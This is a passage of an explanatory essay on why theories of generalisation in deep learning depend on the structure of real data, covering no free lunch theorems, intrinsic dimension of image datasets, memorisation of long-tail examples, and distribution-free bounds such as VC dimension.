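# How the distribution of training data limits theories of generalisation in deep learning

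## Learning from examples and the no free lunch theorem

In deep learning, people build software by training a neural network on examples of a task instead of writing rules for it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the correct outputs on the examples. Trained networks usually give correct outputs for examples outside the training set too. This ability is called generalisation, and a theory of generalisation explains when and why it occurs.

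Any theory of generalisation has to assume something about the data, since a finite set of examples does not logically determine the answer for any other example. Researchers disagree about what to assume. Some results average over every task that could exist, and others must hold for every possible source of data. Real data are much narrower. Photographs and sentences make up a small, highly structured part of the inputs a network could receive, and their labels follow patterns. The no free lunch theorem, from the 1990s, is the clearest example of what follows when a calculation leaves out this structure.

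### The terms of the problem

In supervised learning, each training example is an input with its correct label. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains the standard framework for non-specialists. The *input space* is the set of all inputs a network could receive, such as every possible image of 28 by 28 pixels. The *data distribution* gives the probabilities with which inputs and labels occur in a task, and its *support* is the part of input space to which it gives non-zero probability. The training examples and the new examples on which the network has to perform are all drawn independently from the data distribution.

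The *target function* is the rule that gives each input its correct label. Real labels can be noisy or ambiguous, and then no rule is always right. If 60 percent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, a rule that predicts sex from height alone will be wrong for at least 40 percent of them. The theorems below are easier to follow without noise, so we assume for now that a target function exists.

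A *learner* is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a function from inputs to labels. *Training error* is the fraction of training examples that the function mislabels. *Generalisation error* is its error rate on new examples from the data distribution. Because that distribution is unknown, practitioners estimate generalisation error by the *test error*, the error rate on examples kept out of training. A function with zero training error is an *interpolator*. Practitioners often train neural networks until they interpolate, so it is important to know what distinguishes one interpolator from another.

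Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19, as on a clock face with 19 hours. The training set maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict the output for 0. Most people would guess the function f(x) = x and answer 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three examples just as well and gives 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the examples, or about 288 quintillion.

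A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some functions to others that fit the training data equally well. A good fit from a small family of functions is less likely to be a fluke, but this doesn't determine which small family contains the target. The function f(x) = x belongs to the family of straight lines, which has only 361 members in this world, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the odd-looking cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that begin x³ − 4x² and end in any straight line. Family size alone therefore doesn't justify preferring f(x) = x to the cubic.

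A more general way to express the preference is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a function on a finite input space, the object is the full table of labels. A function that is −1 up to 0.3 and +1 from there on has a very short description, while a function with random values has no description shorter than the table itself. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so researchers estimate it by compression. Its value depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant that does not grow with the object.

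For small objects, that constant can determine which ones count as simple. *Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example with three true-or-false variables x, y and z. Replace them with a (an odd number of the three are true), b (x and y differ) and c (y and z differ). The new variables carry the same information. The parity of x, y and z, which is awkward to express in the old variables, is now just a, and the parity of a, b and c is y.

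### Every learner ties on average

Because a learner could score well by memorising its training set, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) uses *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs absent from the training set. Wolpert proved that every learner has the same expected off-training-set error when the target is *uniformly random*, meaning that all possible functions are equally likely, so each label is an independent fair draw. With two labels, this expected error is 1/2.

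For targets without noise, Ebtekar and colleagues give the proof in a few lines by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k labels, and the training set covers m of the inputs.

1. There are kⁿ functions from inputs to labels. The training set fixes m of the labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain.
2. Pick any unseen input and any label for it. Fixing that label as well leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever label one picked.
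3. The learner's prediction at the unseen input depends only on the training set, so it is the same whichever of the remaining functions is the target. It is right for exactly one in k of them.
4. This holds at every unseen input and for every possible set of training labels, so it survives averaging over both. The expected off-training-set error is 1 − 1/k for any learner whatever.

Functions of three bits illustrate the count. There are 2³ = 8 inputs, from 000 to 111, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them with 0 or 1. Suppose the training set gives label 0 to 000, 001 and 010, and label 1 to 100 and 101. All five labels agree with the rule "copy the first bit". Three inputs remain unseen (011, 110 and 111), so 2³ = 8 functions fit the training set. The table lists these functions, with the number of errors that two learners make on the unseen inputs. One learner copies the first bit and predicts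 0, 1, 1. The other predicts the opposite.

| Label of 011 | Label of 110 | Label of 111 | Errors when copying the first bit | Errors when predicting the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On each unseen input, four functions have label 0 and four have label 1, so each learner makes 12 errors in 24 predictions. Other training labels would change the rows but not the totals. The 256 functions fall into 32 groups of eight, one for each way of labelling the five training inputs, and the average error within every group is 1/2.

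The best-known consequence concerns cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learners. Cross-validation hides part of the training set, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the hidden part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Both procedures turn a training set into a function, so both are learners and have the same average error on unseen inputs across all possible targets. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) granted that it is difficult to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation wins. But there must be as many of these targets as targets on which cross-validation wins, once each is weighted by the size of the win. Experience with earlier tasks does not change this result, because the same counting argument applies to learning from past tasks.

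The general theorem also covers noisy labels. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) makes explicit that the uniform average runs only over the ways labels can depend on inputs, and that the inputs themselves may follow any distribution. This matters for deep learning because it means that the labels must depend on the inputs in some patterned way to escape the theorem, and structure in the inputs alone is not enough. Suppose real images fill only a tiny corner of input space. If the labels in that corner were fair coin tosses, no learner could predict the label of a new image better than chance, however structured the images were.

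### A task that defeats each learner

Textbooks often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem, usually in the form given by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this form. For any learner on tasks with two labels, and any training set size smaller than half the number of inputs, there is a data distribution on which some function makes no errors, but the learner, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training set, returns a function with error of at least 1/8.

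The proof reuses the averaging argument. It takes 2m equally likely inputs and considers all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. A training set of m examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen, and on those the average error over all labellings is 1/2. The error over all 2m inputs therefore averages at least 1/4, so some labelling must give an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the bad task. If p is the probability that the error on this task reaches 1/8, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7 for the expected error to be 1/4 or more.

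The 1/4 bound comes from using a pool of inputs twice the size of the training set. With a pool 100 times the size of the training set, the same argument gives an expected error of at least 0.495. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the limiting form, which is that for any learner and any training set size, there are noise-free tasks on which the expected error is arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The average and worst-case versions of the theorem are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions. In the average version, all learners perform equally well on average under a weighting over targets. The worst-case version needs no weighting and does not imply that learners are equal, so one learner can still be better than another on almost every task that anyone cares about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to results on sequence prediction in which, for every learner, there is another that does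 well wherever the first does and in further situations too, so some learners are better than others but none is best.

The bad task in the worst-case version also depends on the learner and on the amount of data. If the task stays fixed and the training set grows to cover nearly the whole pool of 2m inputs, even a learner that only memorises will master it. The theorem guarantees that for each way of training a network and each amount of data there is some task on which the network fails, but this gives no reason to suspect that recognising photographs is such a task.

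### The assumptions behind the tie

Wolpert's conclusion assumes that all functions have equal weight and that only unseen inputs count towards the score. A smaller condition is that all wrong labels count as equally bad. Wolpert showed in a 1995 working paper that the conclusion fails for squared error. Under squared error, answers near the middle of the range do better on average, even when there is nothing to learn. For example, if the labels are the numbers 0 to 10 and each is equally likely, always answering 5 gives an average squared error of 10, while always answering 0 gives 35.

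Measuring error only on unseen inputs makes a large difference when there are few possible inputs. In the three-bit example, with all eight inputs equally likely, a learner that has memorised five labels and guesses the other three has an average error of 1/2 on unseen inputs, but its average generalisation error, which counts all inputs, is 3/16. The difference shrinks quickly as the input space grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that, for equally likely binary inputs, the expected gap between off-training-set error and ordinary generalisation error is at most the number of training examples divided by the number of possible inputs. With 40 binary features and a million examples, that is less than one in a million. Real inputs are not equally likely, but the work they cite found the two measures close in many realistic cases too. For deep learning, then, the argument probably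 does not depend on which measure is used.

The remaining assumption is that all targets are weighted equally. Critics have objected since the 1990s that learning is impossible by definition when the target is uniformly random. If every label is an independent coin toss, the training labels carry no information about the others, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald develop the objection by asking how the theorem can be consistent with the positive guarantees of learning theory, some of which hold for every data distribution. For example, a learner might pick, from a fixed list of 1,000 functions, the one with the lowest training error. With 10,000 examples, its expected error is within 2 percentage points of that of the best function on the list, whatever the data distribution. This guarantee still holds under uniformly random targets, but it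 is useless there because even the best function on the list has an error close to 1/2.

Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about the world. He takes from it a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the actual distribution of targets. In the three-bit table, suppose "copy the first bit" is the true function with probability 1/2, and the other seven functions share the remaining half equally. The learner that copies the first bit then has an expected off-training-set error of about 0.29, and its opposite about 0.71. If the function in the fifth row, which labels the unseen inputs 1, 0, 0, has probability 1/2 instead, the two errors swap. To show that a given learner will do well, one therefore has to know in which direction real targets depart from uniformity, not just that they do.

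He also argues that all learners perform equally well again when averaged over all possible distributions of targets, so the burden of proof lies on whoever uses a particular learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald convincingly reject this step. Weighting all distributions equally needs a justification just as much as weighting all functions equally did, and nobody has supplied one. But their dispute is about whether learners have a justification in advance of all evidence. Someone who wants to explain why trained networks work can leave that open, because networks do succeed on many tasks and the question is what they and those tasks have in common. Both sides can use the theorem here, since it implies that an explanation that mentions only the network, for instance that it can approximate any function, is incomplete.

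### Nearly all functions are patternless

Weighting all functions equally puts almost all the weight on functions that have no program much shorter than their full table of labels. The labels of a two-label function on N inputs, written in a fixed order, form a string of N bits. Every such string is the table of some function, so there are 2ᴺ functions. Programs are also strings of bits, and only 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ − 1 of them are shorter than N − c bits. Each program outputs at most one table, so fewer than one function in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than its table.

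For inputs of 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries. Fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its table. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits, has a description that is one percent shorter, a saving of roughly 10,000 bits.

Any usable regularity would save far more than 20 bits. If a short rule gave the right label on just 60 percent of the inputs, describing the function by the rule and its exceptions would take about 30,000 fewer bits than listing the full table. Functions that a short rule predicts even that well are therefore a tiny fraction of all functions. An average over all functions is in effect an average over tables of coin tosses, and a learner's performance on functions with a discernible pattern has no noticeable effect on it.

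The same arithmetic shows that a learner with a suitable bias can do well on targets with patterns while doing only negligibly worse than chance on the rest. Suppose a learner makes no errors on any target that a short rule predicts at least 60 percent of the time. The theorem then requires its average error on the remaining, patternless functions to exceed 1/2, but only by about one part in 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, accordingly argue for a universal bias towards compressible targets.

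In many older methods, the practitioner states the learner's bias openly by choosing a restricted family of functions to fit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that deep learning has no such clean division. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so the choice of family rules out almost nothing. Instead, the network and its training procedure together favour some of the functions that fit the training data exactly over others. No one specifies this preference explicitly, and whether it suits a task depends on the task's data. This leaves open what a theory of deep learning may assume about data in place of the uniform average.

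## How small a part of input space real datasets occupy

Real tasks differ from the uniform average in their inputs as well as their labels. The inputs are easier to examine, because we can compare the number of possible images with the number people have collected. A computer usually stores a greyscale pixel as one number with 256 possible values, and a colour pixel as three such numbers, so there are 256ⁿ possible images made of n numbers. The table gives this count for three datasets often used to test theories of generalisation.

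| Dataset | Numbers per image | Possible images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 50,000 |
| ImageNet (photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | over 1 million |

Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images of MNIST size. Nearly all of them look like television static, and a program that picked pixels at random would almost never draw a digit.

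The data distribution could produce far more images than the training set contains. Shifting any selection of the 3,072 numbers in one CIFAR-10 photograph by a single brightness level gives more than 10⁹²⁴ versions, which look identical to a person and which camera sensor noise could plausibly produce. The distribution's support is therefore enormous in absolute terms, but these versions together fill less than one part in 10⁶⁴⁷³ of input space.

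### What repeated inputs achieve without any pattern

Concentrated inputs help a learner even when the labels have no pattern at all. Suppose the target is uniformly random with two labels, and the learner memorises its training examples and guesses elsewhere. A new input x turns up with probability p(x). Each of the m training examples misses x with probability 1 − p(x), so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p(x))ᵐ, and then the learner is wrong half the time. Its expected generalisation error is

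½ Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ᵐ,

where the sum runs over all inputs. This is half the probability that the next input is one the learner has never seen.

With 1,000 equally likely inputs and 3,000 training examples, the learner has not seen about 5 percent of the inputs, so its expected error is about 2.5 percent. If the inputs are instead all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ MNIST-size images, equally likely, a test image is practically never in the training set, and the error is 50 percent. Off-training-set error is 50 percent in both cases, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

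Suzuki (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, extends this idea to uneven distributions and to learners other than memorisers. The bound uses *Rényi entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For an order α between 0 and 1, it is

H = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ p(z)^α,

where z runs over all labelled examples. The exponential of H acts as an effective number of distinct examples. It equals N when N examples are equally likely, and it is smaller when a few of them dominate. Suzuki proved that the gap between training error and generalisation error becomes small once the training set is large enough compared with this effective number, however large the network is. The theorem covers deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples, which leaves out stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.

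Suzuki also proved a matching no free lunch theorem. If we know only an upper limit on the effective number, any learner with fewer examples than about half that limit fails on some distribution and target within the limit. In this sense, improving much on the bound requires assuming more about the task.

The bound is loose for small problems. For the 1,000 inputs and 3,000 examples above, it exceeds 2, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For photographs, it gives no useful guarantee. If sensor noise makes the last binary digit of each number in a CIFAR-10 image effectively random, the effective number of examples is at least 2³⁰⁷², or more than 10⁹²⁴. The bound also does not depend on whether the labels have a pattern. When a target function fixes the label of each input, the label adds nothing to the entropy, so the bound is the same for a simple rule and for a table of random labels.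 Networks learn to classify photographs from 50,000 examples, so they must be using something besides repeated inputs.

### Rare cases and memorisation

The same photograph rarely appears twice, but photographs of the same kind often do. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses this to explain why networks that fit every training label, including odd and wrong ones, can still generalise well. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species in different settings, whose frequencies have a *long tail*, meaning that each rare subpopulation contributes little data but together they make up a substantial share.

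In Feldman's basic model, as in the sum above, each subpopulation is a single item whose label the learner cannot infer from the other items. His numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are items that appear only once. The probability that the next sample is an item not yet seen is also about 17 percent, because nearly the same formula gives both quantities. With ten equally common labels, a guess about an unseen item is wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error of about 15 percent.

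A learner that doesn't fit the items it has seen only once does about 7 percentage points worse. Some of these items are so rare that memorising them is pointless, but others have a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of samples, and will probably come up again. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds after seeing an item once. On average, an item seen once has a frequency of about 0.47/n, about five times that of the rarest item, so memorising them all is worthwhile.

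To extend the result to images, Feldman assumes that all members of a subpopulation have the same label and that fitting one member improves predictions on the rest. This assumes only a local pattern in the labels. The advice to memorise also depends on fairly clean labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes in its survey of this work that memorising can harm performance when many labels are wrong.

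Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet's training images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. For about 32 percent of the images, training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these memorised images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

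They also looked for test images whose correct classification depended noticeably on a memorised training image of the same class. They found 1,462, or 2.92 percent of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. In most of the pairs the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts. The long tail in ImageNet therefore seems real, and memorising it helps, but only on a few percent of test images at the thresholds they chose. For most of the others, the network must be using patterns that many training images share.

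### Regularities in photographs and text

Photographs have statistical regularities that hold across very different scenes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes work from the 1990s in which Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured the images' *power spectrum*, the amount of contrast at each spatial frequency k. Low frequencies correspond to large shapes and high frequencies to fine detail. An image of independent random pixels has the same power at all frequencies. In the photographs, power fell as 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19, so doubling the frequency cut the power by a factor of about 3.5.

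A power law of this kind means that the statistics stay the same when one zooms in or out. When Ruderman and Bialek averaged the pixels in blocks, from 2 by 2 up to 32 by 32, the distribution of contrast kept its shape. Extreme contrasts were also more common than in a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. When Ruderman reduced every pixel to pure black or white, η changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the scaling by modelling an image as overlapping cardboard cut-outs dropped on the ground, each painted a random shade of grey. Nearby pixels usually belong to the same cut-out and match, while brightness jumps at the edges. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a suitable power law, so do the correlations between pixels. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise on images partly because they are well suited to this mixture of smooth regions and sharp edges. They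 add that correlations between pairs of pixels can help separate one object from another but cannot distinguish a cat from a dog. To do that, a network needs correlations among larger groups of pixels. The power spectrum therefore rules out most of input space but does not determine how to label the images that remain.

Text is also concentrated in a small part of its input space. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, nearly all of them gibberish. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. If they followed it exactly in this vocabulary, the 100 most common words would make up about 46 percent of running text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary only 6 percent. Suzuki's bound still tends to zero for many power-law distributions, but slowly. If the frequency of the j-th most common example falls as 1/j², the bound shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root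 of the number of examples, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

Word frequencies capture only part of the structure of text. Shuffling the words of a book keeps every frequency the same but destroys the sense, because it removes the correlations between words, such as a verb agreeing with a subject many words earlier. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) models such correlations in text and images with hierarchies in which small parts combine into larger ones.

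### How many dimensions images have

*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the data. For example, one well-known collection has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. The pictures differ only in camera position, which takes two numbers to specify, and lighting, which takes one, so their intrinsic dimension should be three. The *manifold hypothesis* is the conjecture that real data in general lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

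The usual estimators of dimension use distances between neighbouring data points. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small radius r grows as r^d, so the probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than t times as far away as its nearest is t^(−d). The second neighbour is more than twice as far away in a quarter of cases on a flat sheet, and in about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the dimension of image concepts.

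*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of this method with between 3 and 20 neighbours, and estimates 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The paper checks the method with a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of a dog. Fixing all but d of these numbers at zero gives a set of pictures with at most d dimensions. The estimates were about right for ten free numbers. But with 10,000 pictures and 20 neighbours, the estimate was about 32 for 64 free numbers and 31 for 128. An estimate of 43 for ImageNet therefore doesn't rule out a much higher true value.

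Later work confirms that these estimates are too low. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Estimated dimension usually rises through the early layers of a network, but they proved that the true dimension cannot, because standard layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. This proof concerns layers and does not overturn Pope and colleagues' ranking of datasets, but it shows that a biased estimator cannot be assumed to rank things correctly.

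*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced a newer method that uses diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images. When the noise is slight, the model's correction points straight back towards the surface of real images. Many such corrections around one image show how many independent directions lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the surface's dimension. In experiments that *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites, this method gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9.

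Estimates also vary widely between methods on the same images. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight estimators gave between 8 and 85 dimensions for images of the digit 1, and between 3.5 and 26 for the sculpted face, which should have three. All these figures are well below the number of pixels, so the claim that images have few dimensions for their size seems safe, but the number for a dataset such as MNIST is uncertain by about a factor of ten.

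### Disputes about the manifold hypothesis

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems wrong for images, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. The estimated dimension varied between classes in five of the six datasets they measured.

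Brown and colleagues have less direct evidence that the classes are separate. A generative network that continuously transforms one connected cloud of noise cannot produce a disconnected set of images. If the classes are separate, one small network per class should therefore do better than a single network with the same computing budget. The separate networks did clearly better on MNIST, on a similar dataset of clothing images and on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of house numbers, splitting the images at random worked at least as well as splitting them by class, and on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, the separate networks did worse. If Brown and colleagues are right, their work revises the manifold hypothesis but keeps its main claim, that images have few degrees of freedom.

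Text is a harder case, because words are discrete symbols and don't form a surface. Researchers can test the hypothesis on *token embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words and word fragments. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject the hypothesis at many individual tokens in models such as Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, including ordinary words like "Georgia" and "relations". Models learn embeddings during training, so these results are evidence about how models represent text more than about the text itself. But they make it unsafe to assume that arguments based on smooth surfaces carry over from images to language models.

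Another dispute is over whether networks succeed because new inputs fall between the training examples. One way to define "between" is as inside the *convex hull* of the training set, which contains every weighted average of training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that new examples almost never lie in the hull in more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, in the limit of high dimension, a new point lies in the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

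Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues tested increasingly large patches of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images, and the share of test images inside the hull became negligible long before the patches reached full image size. They found much the same in a trained network's internal representations. At least 90 percent of test images lay inside the hull when they used 10 randomly chosen coordinates of the representation, but with 30 the share fell to 14 percent for MNIST and at most 1 percent for CIFAR and ImageNet.

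New points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. In one synthetic example, the data lie on a one-dimensional curve, but the curve bends through so many directions that new points on it still fall outside the hull. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. The convex-hull result is therefore compatible with the manifold hypothesis, and it mainly shows that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a network will generalise. Distance from the hull may be more informative. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), CIFAR-10 test images lay outside the hull of the training set, but much closer to it than images with shuffled pixels were to their own hull.

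### Why low dimension does not make a target easy

Pope and colleagues found that dimension affects learning. They trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 dimensions. The higher the dimension, the more training pictures the networks needed to reach a given test error, while resizing the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across had little effect. On real datasets the relationship was less regular, and they concluded that dimension is one influence among several. Brown and colleagues found correlations of only −0.24 to −0.27 between estimated dimension and test accuracy among the classes of CIFAR-100, so dimension accounts for 6 to 8 percent of the variation in accuracy.

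The estimated dimensions are also too high for low dimension alone to explain generalisation. Pope and colleagues give the example of learning an arbitrary function on the corners of a d-dimensional cube, which requires sampling all 2^d corners. At their lowest estimate for ImageNet, 26 dimensions, that is 67 million samples, and at their highest, 43, nearly 9 trillion. ImageNet has little more than a million images. If the true dimensions are higher, as the later work suggests, the gap between the samples needed and the images available is much larger.

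Data with an intrinsic dimension of one can still be hard to learn if the labels follow no pattern. For example, a curve can visit every corner of a 20-dimensional cube by moving along one edge at a time. Inputs on this curve have an intrinsic dimension of one, but the cube's 1,048,576 corners can carry any labels, including patternless ones. Guarantees based on intrinsic dimension therefore add conditions, such as a smooth boundary between classes. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also considers how regular the surface the data lie on is, and places real image datasets only in a "potentially learnable" regime.

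Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2021), in *The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor*, tried to measure the relation between inputs and labels directly. Despite the title, their measure depends on the labels. It takes a random walk of a million steps, each from one input to a near neighbour, records the label at every step, and tests whether the sequence of labels looks random. The test can find a pattern even when neighbouring inputs have different labels. For example, if the label is the parity of a string of bits and each step flips one bit, the labels alternate, and the test detects this.

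On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between the orderliness of the sequence and test error was stronger than −0.97. But the comparison was between copies of the same dataset with more and more of the labels randomised, and any measure that tracks the amount of randomisation would correlate well with test error. A second comparison, with nothing randomised, was between the easiest and hardest photographs in a set of cats and dogs. The sequence was again more orderly for the easier photographs, but the two groups were chosen by how well networks classified them.

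In the more informative experiment, Briesch and colleagues kept the labels and corrupted the images. They shuffled the pixels, either in the same way for every image or differently for each one, or replaced them with noise. Test error again closely followed the randomness of the label sequence. Shuffling each image differently changes which images are neighbours, and an image's new neighbours are less likely to share its label.

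## The view that guarantees should hold for every data distribution

Nobody knows the data distribution behind a collection of photographs, and even simple facts about it, such as its intrinsic dimension, are hard to estimate. Learning theorists have therefore long proved guarantees that hold for every distribution, known as *distribution-free bounds*. These bounds remain valid even if someone misjudges how smooth, clustered or low-dimensional the data are, and they also apply to kinds of data that nobody has collected yet.

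These bounds still require independent samples from that distribution. They limit only the gap between training error and generalisation error, so they are compatible with the no free lunch theorem.

### A bound for a finite list of functions

If a function is chosen before anyone looks at the data, each training example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the function's generalisation error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, the probability that the training error on m examples is below the generalisation error by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, the probability of an underestimate of 2 percentage points or more is at most about 0.03 percent.

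However, a learner picks its function after seeing the data, and some bad functions on a long list may fit the data by luck. The standard remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every function on the list at once.

1. For each of the K functions on the list, the probability of an underestimate of t or more is at most e^(−2mt²).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most K times as large.
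3. Setting K e^(−2mt²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives the bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list then satisfies

generalisation error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The bound holds for whichever function the learner picks, because it holds for all of them. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.2 percentage points. With a million times as many functions, it rises only to 3.4 points, because it depends on K only through the logarithm of K.

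Neural networks have far longer lists. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the last term is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, and this one is far higher.

### VC dimension and uniform convergence

Many families contain infinitely many functions but may produce only a few different labellings of m given inputs. The *VC dimension* of a family, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 0 below some cut-off on a line and 1 above it can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely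 many of them.

A family with VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m inputs, if m is at least d. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, that is about 10³⁴ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings. The argument for finite lists then works with small changes, and the gap is at most of the order of √(d ln m / m). This is an example of *uniform convergence*, in which training error is close to generalisation error for every function in the family at once.

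For tasks with two labels, a finite VC dimension is also necessary. Without it, no fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to come close to the family's best function on every distribution. This equivalence is perhaps the best argument for the distribution-free approach, since it identifies exactly which families are learnable without assumptions about the data.

VC dimension depends only on how many labellings a family of functions can produce, not on which ones. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this by taking any function f and reversing the output of every function in the family wherever f equals 1. The new family has the same VC dimension, however strange f is. A small family therefore protects against *overfitting*, a low training error with a high generalisation error, but may not fit the data, while a family large enough to fit any data may overfit.

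### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues tested which side of this trade-off neural networks are on. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image networks with their usual settings. AlexNet, plain fully connected networks and a small version of Inception all reached zero training error on CIFAR-10. Their test error was about 90 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, the full Inception V3 fitted 95.2 percent of about 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

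Zhang and colleagues also kept the labels but shuffled the pixels of each image differently, or replaced them with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, and did so sooner than with random labels. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + p weights can fit any labels on m inputs of p numbers each. For CIFAR-10, this is 103,072 weights, far fewer than standard networks have.

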